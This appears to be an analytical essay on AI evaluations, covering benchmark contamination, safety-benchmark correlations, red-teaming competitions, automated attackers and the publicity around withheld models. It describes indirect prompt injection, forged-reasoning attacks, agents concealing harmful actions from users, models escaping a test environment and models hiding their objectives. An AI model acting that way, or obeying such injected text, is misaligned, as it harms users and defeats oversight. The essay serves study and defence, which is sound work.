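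Scores still kept rising. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of the tasks, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard run by a testing company. That score is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. If 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks were faulty, then about 82 of the full 500 were, and a model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%. Claude Opus 5 missed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. A very good programmer might guess some of the unstated requirements, but memory of the published fixes probably also helped.

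Vals AI no longer runs SWE-bench Verified on new models because scores have reached the ceiling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, although it had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%.

OpenAI's recommended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, did not last long either. It came from Scale AI, a human-data vendor, and had longer and more realistic tasks. Within eight months, the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis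 had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied answers from the projects' edit histories.

Scaffolds seem to matter less than they did in 2024. That year, GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. By 2026, Vals AI was giving every model the same minimal scaffold, with a command line as its only tool. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% that way, slightly more than the 85.8% it scored in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent. Scaffolds still make some difference, and Epoch's scores improved significantly when it upgraded its own in February 2026. But models now seem to do much of what once required a clever scaffold. If so, good tasks and reliable graders are probably worth more to a developer than another scaffold.

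### Research skills and longer tasks

OpenAI has published two other benchmarks that measure abilities it both worries about and wants. MLE-bench (2024) consists of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. In PaperBench (2025), a model has to replicate 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch. Both are relevant to the threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework.

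A Kaggle competition would be more convenient for training than replicating a paper, because a computer can calculate its numerical score. A training team could use it almost as it stands. Replicating a paper has no such score, so OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to split the job into 8,316 smaller requirements, which a second language model grades. This grading costs more and can be wrong, but it gives a model that fails to replicate a paper credit for the parts it got right. Partial credit helps in reinforcement learning, where a model that always scores zero has nothing to learn from.

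METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which it usually sets at a 50% success rate rather than AISI's 80%. A review of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explains how it works. METR paid people to attempt the tasks, with bonuses for speed or success, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then gave the same tasks to twelve models released between 2019 and 2025. For each model, METR fitted a curve in which the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is:

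1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. GPT-2's horizon was two seconds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 50 minutes and o3's was nearly two hours. On average the horizon doubled about every seven months.

A time horizon summarizes many results, so nobody can train on it directly. Its by-products are the tasks used to measure it and the forecast it supports. METR has to keep building longer tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that rapid progress requires much longer ones. These are expensive to make properly. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. Developers who want agents that can work for days also need long tasks with dependable grading,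 so METR's suite would be valuable to them if they could obtain it.

### How closely safety scores follow capability

Everyone agrees that coding benchmarks measure capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how many benchmarks described as safety benchmarks also mostly measure capability. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

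They began with 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and the results of 26 chat models. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. Principal component analysis then found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. If *z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled result on benchmark *j* and *w*ⱼ is that benchmark's weight, the model's capabilities score is:

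*C*ᵢ = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*ᵢ₁₂

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, after reversing the scoring of some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse order.

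| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
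| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could improve its scores on them just by training a bigger model. The correlation can depend heavily on the metric. The Brier score and calibration error are both common measures of whether a model's confidence is justified, but the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error had only 20.1%.

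The most relevant result for dangerous capability evaluations concerns WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues correctly conclude that such tests are not prone to safetywashing, since more capable models get worse safety scores. But the same result means that a test of dangerous biology knowledge ranked the models in nearly the same order as a general capability score. Someone who wanted a development target would only need to reverse the safety score. This doesn't show that training a model on WMDP would make it better at anything else, because a correlation across 26 different models is weak evidence of what training one of them on one test would do.

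*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) later used this data to select nine benchmarks that do not simply measure capability. Apart from three jailbreak tests, many of these benchmarks barely correlated with one another, so what they measure besides capability is not a single property called safety.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for agents. With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and correctly recognising harmless behaviour (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared with 18 models (+0.02), which shows the risk of drawing conclusions from a few models. On R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe actions in a log, the link with capability depended on the metric. The headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with a general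 knowledge test, but the share of harmless logs judged correctly had a correlation of only 0.16.

R-Judge's headline score is also flawed because a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69 and beat five of the 21 models with valid results. A developer could therefore raise a model's score without making the model safer or more capable.

Results from uplift trials are harder to confuse with capability progress. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose dividing people's performance on a harmful task with AI by their performance without it. A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing. These trials are too slow to serve as training environments, which is an advantage because it limits their use in capability development. However, Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest using cheap benchmarks to predict the ratio for new models, and those would have the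 same problems as other capability benchmarks.

### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Some people who work on AI risk compare aggressive elicitation with gain-of-function research in biology. In the most controversial version of that research, scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, to learn which natural changes to watch for. Critics object that an accident could cause the pandemic the work was meant to prevent, and that a published method could help someone make the virus on purpose. An evaluator does something similar when they train a model to hack better in order to find out how well it could hack.

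The comparison works best for fine-tuning, which can create an ability the model lacked. It works less well for a new prompt, because any user could have typed the same words. Most evaluations fall between the two. A virus can also spread by itself after one mistake, which a model on a developer's servers usually can't do. Containment can still fail, as it did when models broke out of OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

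In another respect, the comparison with flu research is too favorable to AI evaluation. A more contagious flu has no market, so a virologist who makes one has no product team waiting to use the technique. An AI developer has a strong commercial reason to keep a method that makes its model better at finding software flaws, because finding flaws is useful to defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a 100% score on the hacking test ExploitBench among the model's achievements.

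Biology suggests some precautions, such as keeping the most dangerous methods secret. Evaluators can likewise withhold their tasks and transcripts, which also reduces contamination. But the developer that paid for a private test still has it, and is the organisation best placed to train on it.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The most common reply is that product teams already work harder at elicitation than evaluators do. METR's experiment with GPT-4 supports this, since OpenAI's own training helped most. If a company has hundreds of engineers improving its coding agent, a small evaluation team is unlikely to discover something the engineers would not soon have found themselves. SWE-bench existed before the Preparedness team worked on it, and developers could have repaired it themselves for commercial reasons.

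This reply is weaker for abilities that product teams neglect. For example, a company may have nobody working on advice for troubleshooting virus experiments until its evaluators start building tests for it. The evaluators could then be ahead of everyone else.

Another reply is that sharing the information does more good than harm. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, ARC founder Paul Christiano (2023) argued that publishing what models can and can't do significantly reduces risk, even if it attracts more investment to the field. His argument covered test tasks, results, and small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results. Outsiders need such information to judge how much danger they face, and regulators and rival companies have little reason to prepare for an ability they have never heard of.

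Christiano's second, more controversial argument was that progress on agents might be harmless or even good for safety, because agents at the time broke a job into steps that a person could read. In the discussion under *Thoughts on sharing information*, he said that either argument was enough to justify publication. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, rejected the second argument because he expected developers to train agents from start to finish on complicated tasks, which would make their reasoning harder to follow. Christiano guessed that such training would make at most a marginal difference to performance.

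Habryka was closer to the truth on that point. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 update, calculates that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and links the faster pace to spending on reinforcement learning. This undermines Christiano's second argument but doesn't affect his first, and Habryka thought that sharing information about capabilities was probably good overall. The role of reinforcement learning also changes which by-products of evaluation deserve caution. In 2023 people worried about publishing clever scaffolds, but reinforcement learning uses tasks and graders, which evaluators tend to publish more freely.

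Another participant in the discussion proposed asking what people would have tried anyway. At the time, someone had built ChaosGPT, an agent with instructions to destroy humanity. Cautiously imitating it in a controlled setting before a model's release makes the world safer, because someone was going to try it regardless. The benefit is far less clear if the evaluator builds a much better version than anyone else would have attempted. ARC's evaluators were cautious, and left the transcripts and the details of their agents out of their report on GPT-4 and Claude. Christiano thought they should eventually publish much more.

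Funders have faced the same choice. When Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, offered grants for agent benchmarks, it excluded projects to build more capable agents but accepted that benchmark makers would need fairly capable ones to get accurate results. In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, a staff member who considered acceleration harmful describes asking 47 senior people in the field whether the grants would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were on the positive side. These were the opinions of people who already worked on reducing AI risk, and none of them had data on how much acceleration the grants would cause.

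### What would show a real acceleration

The most convincing evidence would be an experiment. A developer could train two copies of a model, one with an evaluator's tasks and graders and the other with the best materials the developer would otherwise have used, and compare them on unrelated problems. If the first copy did better, the difference would be a fair estimate of what the evaluation contributed. No frontier developer appears to have published such a comparison.

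Academic work shows that the method behind SWE-bench can produce training environments. In 2024 researchers applied it to other software projects to create SWE-Gym, a set of 2,438 tasks, and agents trained on these tasks improved considerably on SWE-bench Verified. However, the researchers used smaller open models, and the method came from the academics who made the original benchmark. The Preparedness team contributed better tests and better software for running them, and nobody has measured the separate effect of those improvements.

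Contamination is limited evidence that evaluation work helps capability development. Benchmark material did end up in training data, but it came from popular public code that developers would have collected anyway. OpenAI also concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected real improvements in programming. A model that remembers 67 answers scores higher but may be no better at fixing software it hasn't seen.

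Timing can't settle the question either. Progress on METR's measure sped up around the time SWE-bench Verified came out, but so did spending on reinforcement learning, which is a much more plausible main cause. A useful benchmark could also speed up the whole industry by several weeks without showing up in the public data. At tenfold growth a year, bringing progress forward by a month would lengthen a model's time horizon by only about 21%, and METR describes the uncertainty in its estimates as very wide. Developers' training records would be more informative, since they show which tasks and graders went into each model and where those came from.

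## How red-teaming findings become fixes and training data

When a red-teaming attack works, the developer gets the exact input and the response the model shouldn't have given, and can use both to make the next version more resistant to attack. A capability evaluation rarely leads to a fix so directly. It may show that a model can write exploits, but the developer still has to decide what to do about it.

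### Scope and the definition of a violation

A red team first decides which version of the model to attack, which harms to look for, and what the attacker controls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can only type messages from those who can tamper with a tool's output or the model's memory. The distinction matters for agents because they read emails and web pages written by strangers, who can hide instructions in them to hijack the agent. This is called *indirect prompt injection*.

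The scope of a red-teaming exercise limits what testers can find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and had an AI attacker follow each one against five open models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not, although other differences between the original instructions may explain part of that gap. Changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). They conclude that an exercise cannot rule out harms that its instructions did not tell testers to look for.

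Testers also have to agree in advance on what counts as a violation. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes Scale AI's procedure. Graders score what the user asked for before they see the response, then separately score how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. Refusing a legitimate request also counts as a failure. In a test with 1,849 prompts, the worst model, which had open weights, produced violations 44% of the time, while the two best closed models stayed below 1%.

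Disagreements about what counts as a jailbreak can have serious consequences. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after Anthropic launched it, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. The US government later ordered the company to cut off access to the model, apparently because of another reported bypass. Anthropic said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. An attack can therefore get past a safeguard without giving the attacker anything new.

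### Attempts and the attack success rate

Once the rules are in place, people or automated attackers make their attempts. The usual summary is the *attack success rate*:

attack success rate = violations ÷ attempts

The violation rate depends on the attackers and the rules as well as the model. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts with simple prompts and get 20 violations, a rate of 2%. One of them then finds a trick that works half the time, and the team uses it in another 400 attempts, which raises the overall rate to about 16%. If a manager then decides to count only responses that a real attacker could use, the rate may fall.

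| Invented example | Violations | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompts only | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Simple prompts plus the new trick | 220 | 1,400 | 15.7% |
| The same attempts under the stricter definition | 55 | 1,400 | 3.9% |

The model never changed. The testers could also have lowered the rate by adding thousands of careless attempts.

Published studies sometimes make the mistake of comparing success rates based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a study in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method succeeded on a request if any of 392 responses broke the rules, while the second had only one response per request. To show how much this matters, they sent undisguised requests from a different study to an older Llama model. That study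 had reported a 31% success rate for the model with one response per request. With 50 responses per request and a more random setting, at least one response broke the rules for 83% of the requests.

Mistakes in grading can also distort the rate. Another language model often decides which responses are violations. If the true rate is *α*, and this judge catches a share *t* of real violations but wrongly flags a share *f* of acceptable responses, the expected result is:

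measured rate = *tα* + *f*(1 − *α*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true violation rate of 50%, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured rates could still be 60% and 46% if the judge made different kinds of mistakes on the two models. It might catch 90% of the first model's violations and wrongly flag 30% of its acceptable responses, but catch 76% of the second model's violations and wrongly flag 16% of its acceptable responses.

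### Two public competitions

One of the largest public red-teaming exercises ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, hosted it, and AISI and developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as handling medical records or shopping for a customer. They didn't know which model they were attacking. Automated judges graded the attacks, and human experts handled appeals.

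The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts and caused more than 62,000 policy violations, or about 3.4% of attempts. The paper reports an overall rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions rather than attempts. On that measure, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. Contestants got every model to violate policy on every type of behaviour they targeted.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one try per behaviour, the attacks caused violations on 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. With ten tries, most models failed on nearly all behaviours. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break.

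Gray Swan ran another competition in late 2025, limited to indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and then gave the user a final answer that hid it. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

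Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and the stricter definition, which also required concealment, roughly halved that rate. Participants asked for a ruling on only 67,634 of their attempts, and dividing by that number instead would give an overall rate of 12.8%.

The similar overall rates in the two competitions, 3.4% and 3.2%, aren't evidence that models had stopped improving, because the models, scenarios and rules were all different. A model with a low rate can still have many weaknesses. Participants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final results.

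### Grading and handover

Each successful attack becomes a *finding*, a record that the developer's staff can act on. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a platform where a finding contains the prompt, the response, a severity grade and a link to the full conversation.

Severity determines what to fix first. Under Scale AI's rules, a working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check their own code, but a critical one if the user named a target. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for cyber jailbreaks, based on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. A jailbreak can become less serious over time. Anthropic's example is one that lets a model find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The jailbreak would have been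 severe in December 2021, when no tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero now that every scanner detects it.

The red team then has to get its findings to somebody who can change the model or the product around it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how this worked when UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August 2025. The two teams met roughly once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the problem, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or trained its classifiers (smaller models that screen for harmful content) further.

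The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent during the same summer. It combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the sequence worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A fix this fast is more realistic for a software flaw than for a weakness in the model itself, which may require further training.

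*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes red-teaming of generative AI as fragmented and recommends better communication between testers and system owners so that findings lead to mitigations.

### From records to training data

A developer can turn a finding into training data with little extra work. To train better refusals, it keeps the attacker's prompt and replaces the bad response with the one the model should have given. To train a classifier, it labels the prompt as harmful and adds similar but harmless prompts, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block the whole topic. It can also save the attack as a regression test, which every later version must pass before release.

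Human testers rarely produce enough examples for large-scale training, so OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the attacker alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for causing a failure, such as a successful prompt injection, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack while still completing their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find stronger attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the finished GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

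Red-teaming is closer to mitigation than capability testing is, because developers can use the same attack to find a weakness, help remove it and later check whether the fix worked. But a model that is very good at hijacking other models would also be valuable to criminals. OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more prompt-injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over. For example, in the late 2025 competition, one participant submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Counting them as 63 separate discoveries would greatly overstate what the developers had learned.

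### Testing the repair

After a repair, the red team attacks again. *ARES* (2026), which describes an automated system for finding and repairing weaknesses, reports that the rate at which attacks exposed a vulnerability fell from 63.5% to 4.3% after one round of repairs. Many of the remaining failures involved ambiguous requests, and trying to eliminate them typically made a model refuse too many legitimate requests. A useful retest therefore measures wrongful refusals as well as violations, because otherwise a developer could get a perfect score by making the model refuse everything.

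A measured failure rate also depends on the attacker. OpenAI measured the 0.05% failure rate in scenarios it had not used for training, but it used the same attacker whose attacks had trained the model, and a different attacker might do better. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 on scenarios recreated from the late-2025 competition, human red-teamers found a working attack in 13% of them and GPT-Red in 84%, so a developer that had relied on the humans would have missed most of the weaknesses.

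The effort behind failed attacks can be more informative than the success rate. SC Media reports that a public bug bounty for Fable 5 attracted about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two attacks worked, both on specific, simpler tasks. The hours spent are more reassuring than the 0.002% success rate, because many of the attempts may have been poor. AISI's tests of OpenAI's safeguards gave similar evidence. Near the end of testing, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the full system, and developing them triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

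### Fixes that customers want

Many of these repairs also improve the product. In one scenario from the late-2025 competition, an assistant hid an email about an important contract deadline from its user. In another test, GPT-Red persuaded an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. A business would pay to prevent either problem even if it didn't care about catastrophic risk.

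OpenAI says that GPT-Red used as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, "an unprecedented amount of compute dedicated purely for improving safety". "Purely" is hard to defend, because the training also serves OpenAI's business. The company sells agents that browse the web and use customers' accounts, and few people would trust one that any website could hijack. OpenAI's account of the work with CAISI and AISI lists "increasing adoption of AI" among the results. Part of the training also rewarded the defending models for completing ordinary tasks, although OpenAI found that their general capabilities did not change.

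Safeguards against biological misuse are different, because most customers gain nothing from them and some lose access to legitimate help. Anthropic blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin", and made that margin larger for Fable 5's cyber safeguards than for earlier models. Better testing of these safeguards can still help sales. Anthropic later adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests. A company can use the same set of labelled conversations to stop more attackers or to turn away fewer customers, and usually wants to do both.

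### The criticism that red-teaming is for show

Some red-teaming exercises end with a report and no visible fix. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and Anthropic's first two Claude models. All six found harmful or risky behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Some of the proposed mitigations were only ideas, and it was often hard to tell whether the developers had dealt with the problems adequately. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every AI safety concern verges on "security theater", measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

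The six cases are weaker evidence about releases than they seem, because they came from public reports and news stories, which could easily have missed a model that a red team had quietly stopped. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues also acknowledge that companies may do effective work in private, and that every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object mainly to vague promises of red-teaming as a substitute for other safeguards. They propose specifying, for each exercise, who will make the fixes, how to check that they work, and who is accountable. An internal team may be reluctant to recommend stopping a release, and outsiders usually lack the power to stop one.

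By that standard, AISI's work with OpenAI was more than theatre. The testers reported problems, OpenAI changed its safeguards, and the testers then found them harder to beat, though the published account is OpenAI's own. The wider trend is also encouraging. In Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that in 2024 clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day, and that developers have since made their models substantially more robust. Gray Swan sells testing to those developers, so he has an interest in saying that it works.

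Prompt injection will probably need repeated rounds of testing and repair, since OpenAI thinks it is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). How long each round takes therefore matters. In the spring 2025 competition, which OpenAI co-sponsored, contestants fooled models with forged text that looked like the model's own reasoning. The same general approach had the highest success rate of any strategy in the late-2025 competition. OpenAI later described one version of it as a new class of attack that an early GPT-Red had discovered, with success rates that reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1. By July 2026, more than a year after contestants had publicly exposed a very similar weakness, OpenAI had brought the rate below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

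## How test results serve as publicity

Developers publish many of their findings about hazards, and those findings can help sell the model. A bank's security team, for example, might want to buy a model that can break into the bank's systems, even though such a model also endangers the bank. An admission of danger can be more persuasive than an ordinary advertisement, since companies don't usually call their own products dangerous. Developers can benefit in this way even when they are sincere, because a true warning about a model's hacking ability is also a statement that the model is good at hacking.

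### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and declined to release it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam and phishing. OpenAI released a much smaller version instead and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

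OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 was also a product launch. In it, the company said the model's writing was of "unprecedented quality", invited readers to apply for jobs, and included a table of ten results that all beat the previous record. The table listed only the records, although OpenAI admitted in the text that GPT-2 was far from the best at tasks such as summarisation and translation. OpenAI gave much less evidence of danger. It listed malicious uses it could imagine, but reported no test of whether GPT-2 made them easier.

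The tests came later, as OpenAI released larger and larger versions of GPT-2. According to MIT Technology Review, the first was 8% of the full size and the next about a quarter. When OpenAI released the full model that November, it reported a Cornell University survey in which people rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next-largest version. Another partner had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

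That could mean the delay worked or that there had never been much to fear. The delay can't have kept the technology from determined people for long. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling had replicated it by August. The decision may still have influenced others. OpenAI lists two organisations that also held back large models in the following months: the AI company Hugging Face, and a group from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI.

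### The restricted release of Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described it as a general-purpose model that was "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic also published a 244-page system card. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the company's first system card for a model it wasn't selling, and it announced no plans to sell the model.

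This time the developer had tested for the hazard before raising the alarm. Anthropic's red team had Mythos Preview search for undiscovered flaws. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had worried less about the model finding flaws than about its ability to turn them into working parts of an attack and combine those parts into a complete one. They gave this ability as one of the main reasons for restricting access.

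Companies got access through Project Glasswing, a programme in which they used the model to find and fix flaws in important software. ABI Research's *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing* counted 40 firms at the start. Anthropic promised $100 million in free usage and would then charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In June it added 150 organisations in industries such as power and healthcare, for a total of about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

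Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public that month. It is based on Mythos 5 but sends many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that researchers quickly objected to the rerouting. By September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* was describing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was available only to vetted organisations that worked on cyberdefence or the life sciences, at first all in the United States.

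In November, seven months after the first warning, Mythos had a product page, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, with prices starting at $8 and $40 per million tokens, 68% less than the original rates. One table lists scores for rediscovering known software flaws and designing proteins alongside those for business workflows and robotics. OpenAI has done much the same with GPT-6 Astra's hacking score.

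### What critics and outside testers found

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, has written several essays about Mythos. His first reaction was mixed. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he credited Anthropic with "admirable restraint" and said the real lesson was the lack of government oversight. He was more hostile later, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, where he argued that the model was only incrementally better than its predecessors and that openly available models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote.

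Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, describes a routine of "scare, hype, release" going back to GPT-2. He notes that three people who worked on the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, are now at Anthropic. The pattern is real, but the two releases ended differently. OpenAI eventually published the model it had withheld, while Anthropic has made the underlying model widely available only with safeguards. As of September, those safeguards still stopped ordinary users of Fable 5.1 from writing exploits with it.

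Outsiders can partly judge whether the warning was exaggerated. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport notes that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, and calls this "solid incremental progress". By the same figures, the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Neither comparison measures how much easier an attack has become.

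Epoch AI looked at about fifteen cyber benchmarks and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills, since an attacker needs both. It concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits, which supports the claim Cheng and colleagues considered most important. This conclusion also suggests that Marcus's comparison with open models is limited, because a simplified test of finding flaws may leave out exploit development, where Mythos had improved most.

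AISI's results were less dramatic than the headlines. Mythos Preview outperformed every earlier model but could not reliably attack well-defended networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. But within weeks, a newer version became the first model to complete AISI's harder cyber range. Anthropic's main technical claim has therefore held up fairly well, though anyone who took the announcement to mean that the model could break into any company at will was misled.

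Anthropic's motives are harder to check. Refusing to sell a product is usually good evidence that a company means what it says, because it gives up revenue. But ABI Research cites a shortage of computing power as another reason for the limited release. If Anthropic couldn't have served everyone anyway, it gave up less revenue than it appeared to. Project Glasswing also introduced the model to many large organisations that could become paying customers once their free usage ran out.

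### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic uses safety to present itself to investors from the first page of its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It filed the document on October 26, 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public. On the cover, Anthropic states that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and describes this structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility".

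*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that it may become worse at measuring how well its models are aligned, because they are getting better at concealing their objectives. These passages are weak evidence of a marketing strategy, because securities law makes a company liable if it leaves important risks out of a prospectus.

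Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, made nearly the opposite complaint to Marcus's. He thought Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic doesn't seem to believe that fear helps sell shares, whether or not it helps sell the model.

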